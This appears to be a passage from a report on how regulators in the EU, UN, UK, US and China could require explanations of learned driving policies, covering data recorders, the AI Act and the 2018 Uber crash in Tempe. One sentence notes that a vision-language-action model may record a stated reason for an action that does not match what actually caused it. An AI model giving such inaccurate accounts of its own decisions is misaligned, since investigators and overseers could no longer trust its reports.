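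A manufacturer that does use counterfactual scenes would probably have to defend the software that made them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft guidance covers the credibility of simulations and other test environments. EU law requires a summary of a similar assessment. An image generator like OCTET's would be difficult to defend because reproducing a scene, even without edits, sometimes changed the driving model's decision.

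A separate WP.29 group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles, due in June 2027. The planned topics in GlobalAutoRegs' agenda include traceability, assurance arguments and confidence based on several sources of evidence. Their inclusion could give explanations a clearer role. A related paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises states that retraining a regulated system creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate again. Explanations should also be validated again, since retraining can change which features a policy uses.

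### How EU law asks about the system's logic

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the EU approval of fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

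Annex I of the original regulation lists the information a manufacturer must submit. The items closest to an explanation of the model are 17.6.2, an outline of the software architecture, and 17.6.3, the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". Annex 4 of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, similarly requires the manufacturer to show how it determined the system's logic during design and development.

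For hand-written software, the answer might be a specification that the car must brake for any person in its path. For a learned policy, a manufacturer could describe the network, the recordings it trained on and the tests it passed. That would truthfully explain how the logic came about, but the same description could fit both a policy that brakes for people and one that brakes for paint. Regulators also ask for the test scenarios, methods and results, including the uncertainty and interpretation of those results (items 17.7.2 to 17.7.6). An assessor could therefore reasonably ask what the tests show about the features the policy uses.

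Two of the performance requirements in Annex II are closer to requirements about those features. Point 2.1.1.1 applies when the car can't avoid putting someone's life at risk, and forbids the system to weigh people by their personal characteristics. An engineer could check hand-written software for a rule that does this, but a learned policy has no such rule. The obvious alternative is a counterfactual test, in which the engineer would take a scene where the car can't avoid everyone, change one person's apparent age or sex, and check whether the planned path changes. Size and walking speed would have to stay the same, because the policy may legitimately use them to predict where someone will be.

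Point 1.1.3 requires anticipatory behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, including those partly hidden. If removing a pedestrian from the kerb never changes the planned speed, the vehicle may not meet this requirement. CADET's geometric score would treat the same lack of response as correct. Manufacturers therefore need to check that a method for removing shortcuts doesn't also remove caution that the law requires.

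### What the recorder keeps

Paragraph 8 of UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It records events such as the driving system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a collision. Its main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the driving system was in control. EU Regulation 2022/1426 has a similar list in point 9.1 of Annex II. For each event, the car must record a flag, the reason "as appropriate", the date, the time and the position, and investigators must be able to identify the software version.

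Suppose a policy that relies on crosswalk stripes fails to detect a pedestrian crossing well away from them, and the car hits her. The record shows when the system was switched on and when it detected the collision, but it has no entry for the start of an emergency manoeuvre because the policy never began one. An investigator can conclude that the system was driving and did not treat the situation as an emergency. But the record would look the same if the camera had failed to capture her, if the perception system had missed her, or if the policy had received her position and not acted on it.

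Ordinary braking isn't on the list either, so if the same policy brakes for stripes at a hundred empty crossings, the recorder need not store any of those events, although they would be the best warning of the fault. The reason field doesn't help much, since the Annex II provisions don't specify how the software should determine the reason or how anyone should check it. A vision-language-action model could fill the field with its stated reason, but that reason may not match what caused the car to act.

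To reconstruct a decision fully, an investigator has to run the same software on the same input, with the same stored state from earlier frames and, if the model generates trajectories from random noise, the same random numbers. Of these, the EU list guarantees only that the investigator can identify the software. Storing uncompressed input from eight two-megapixel cameras, at three bytes per pixel and ten frames per second, would take 480 MB per second, or about 14 GB for 30 seconds. A list of 20 objects with ten four-byte numbers each, stored at the same rate, would take only 8 kB per second, or 240 kB for 30 seconds.

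GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK about "detected objects" in the new UN rules on data storage. A record of detected objects would help an investigator tell a perception failure from a planning failure. If the record held every object and value that a planner like PlanT 2.0 received, it might even be enough to repeat the planner's decision and run removal tests. It would not be enough for a policy that plans directly from camera images.

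### Does the EU AI Act fill the gap?

The explanation rules in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) don't apply directly to a driving policy in a type-approved car. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the people who deploy them to interpret their output, and to come with information on any features that help explain it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

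The AI Act lists vehicle type-approval law in Section B of Annex I. Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products in that section from nearly all the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The requirements can still affect vehicles indirectly, because Article 109 requires the Commission to take them into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under Article 11 of the general vehicle safety regulation.

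Regulation 2022/1426 is based on that Article 11, so a future amendment could add a duty drawn from Article 13. Even then, "taking into account" leaves the Commission a lot of freedom, and it could decide that the operating manual and the recorder already provide enough transparency. Article 13 was also written for deployers who have to interpret an output, such as a bank employee reading a credit score, while a passenger in a driverless car doesn't have to interpret the planned path.

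### The UK, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how safely vehicles drive. Under section 2, the government must write a statement of safety principles, framed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company will be legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act leaves most of the detail about what this company must document or record to later rules, and the government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

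Two provisions of the Act could make explanations matter. Section 24 makes it an offence to give false information, or withhold information, that is relevant to a vehicle's safety. A company would take a serious legal risk if it submitted convincing attention maps but withheld removal tests that contradicted them. Part 3 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. They have more reason than a court to ask which features a driving policy relied on, because the answer may affect every car with the same software.

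In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No federal authority approves an automated driving system before sale, and the federal safety standards don't require manufacturers to explain how such a system makes decisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead requires companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. These reports describe the crash and the conditions, but not why the driving model acted as it did. In 2026 NHTSA asked for permission to collect the reports for three more years, with fewer requirements and a sharper focus on safety-critical information.

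NHTSA can demand much more once it suspects a defect. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless cars after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled its software that December. A counterfactual test would suit this kind of case because engineers could take a scene with a stopped bus, change only the bus's flashing lights and stop arm, and see whether the planner responds to them or just to a large stationary vehicle. US law allows NHTSA to ask for such evidence in an investigation, but manufacturers don't have to produce it beforehand.

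China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and level 4 systems, which don't rely on one. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told a WP.29 working party in January that the national rule builds on the draft UN text and adds more detailed provisions. The published summary gives specific requirements for behaviour, such as where a car must stop when its system can't continue, but doesn't mention how a manufacturer should explain a learned model.

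A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, has required data recorders in new types of automated vehicle since January 2026. The recorded data include the vehicle's motion, the state of the automated system and the driving environment. Because it covers the driving environment, the Chinese record could be more useful than the EU's list of events for finding out what the system had detected, though it still wouldn't show which of those things changed the plan.

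### A crash that investigators could reconstruct

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The public record of what the car's software computed is unusually detailed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published its final report in 2019, used the car's logs and video, the software's design, and a simulation. The logs showed how the system had classified her in the final seconds before the crash.

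| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, so it was roughly 110 m away when the system first detected her. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m. The sensors had therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, and the failure came at a later stage of the system.

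The NTSB found that whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. The design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system finally detected the danger, it delayed its response for one second, a feature meant to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the safety operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. It also criticised Uber's safety management. An explanation of the software would not have revealed the operator's distraction or the problems with safety management.

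For this system, an attention map would have added little to the logs. It might even have been misleading, because a bright patch on the woman would have been consistent with the system tracking her, even though she had almost no effect on its plan until the last moments. A counterfactual test before the crash could have been valuable. Moving a pedestrian from a crosswalk to an unmarked stretch of road, with everything else unchanged, might have exposed the design gap without anyone reading the code.

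Today, a car in a similar crash might be driven by a policy that maps camera images directly to a trajectory. The policy might have no classifications to log, and no engineer would have written the assumption that people use crosswalks. Investigators could replay the recorded images, then remove the bicycle or place the woman on a crosswalk and see when the policy starts to brake. They would need the original images and software, and would have to check the edits carefully. Uber's test car had stored its sensor data, but if a car recorded only the events on the EU list, investigators would have no images to edit.

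Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. In the simulation, the new version identified the woman and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that it could handle the recorded scene. To find out whether Uber had corrected the general fault, the investigators would have needed results from other scenes, with people crossing at different places, at different speeds and without a bicycle.
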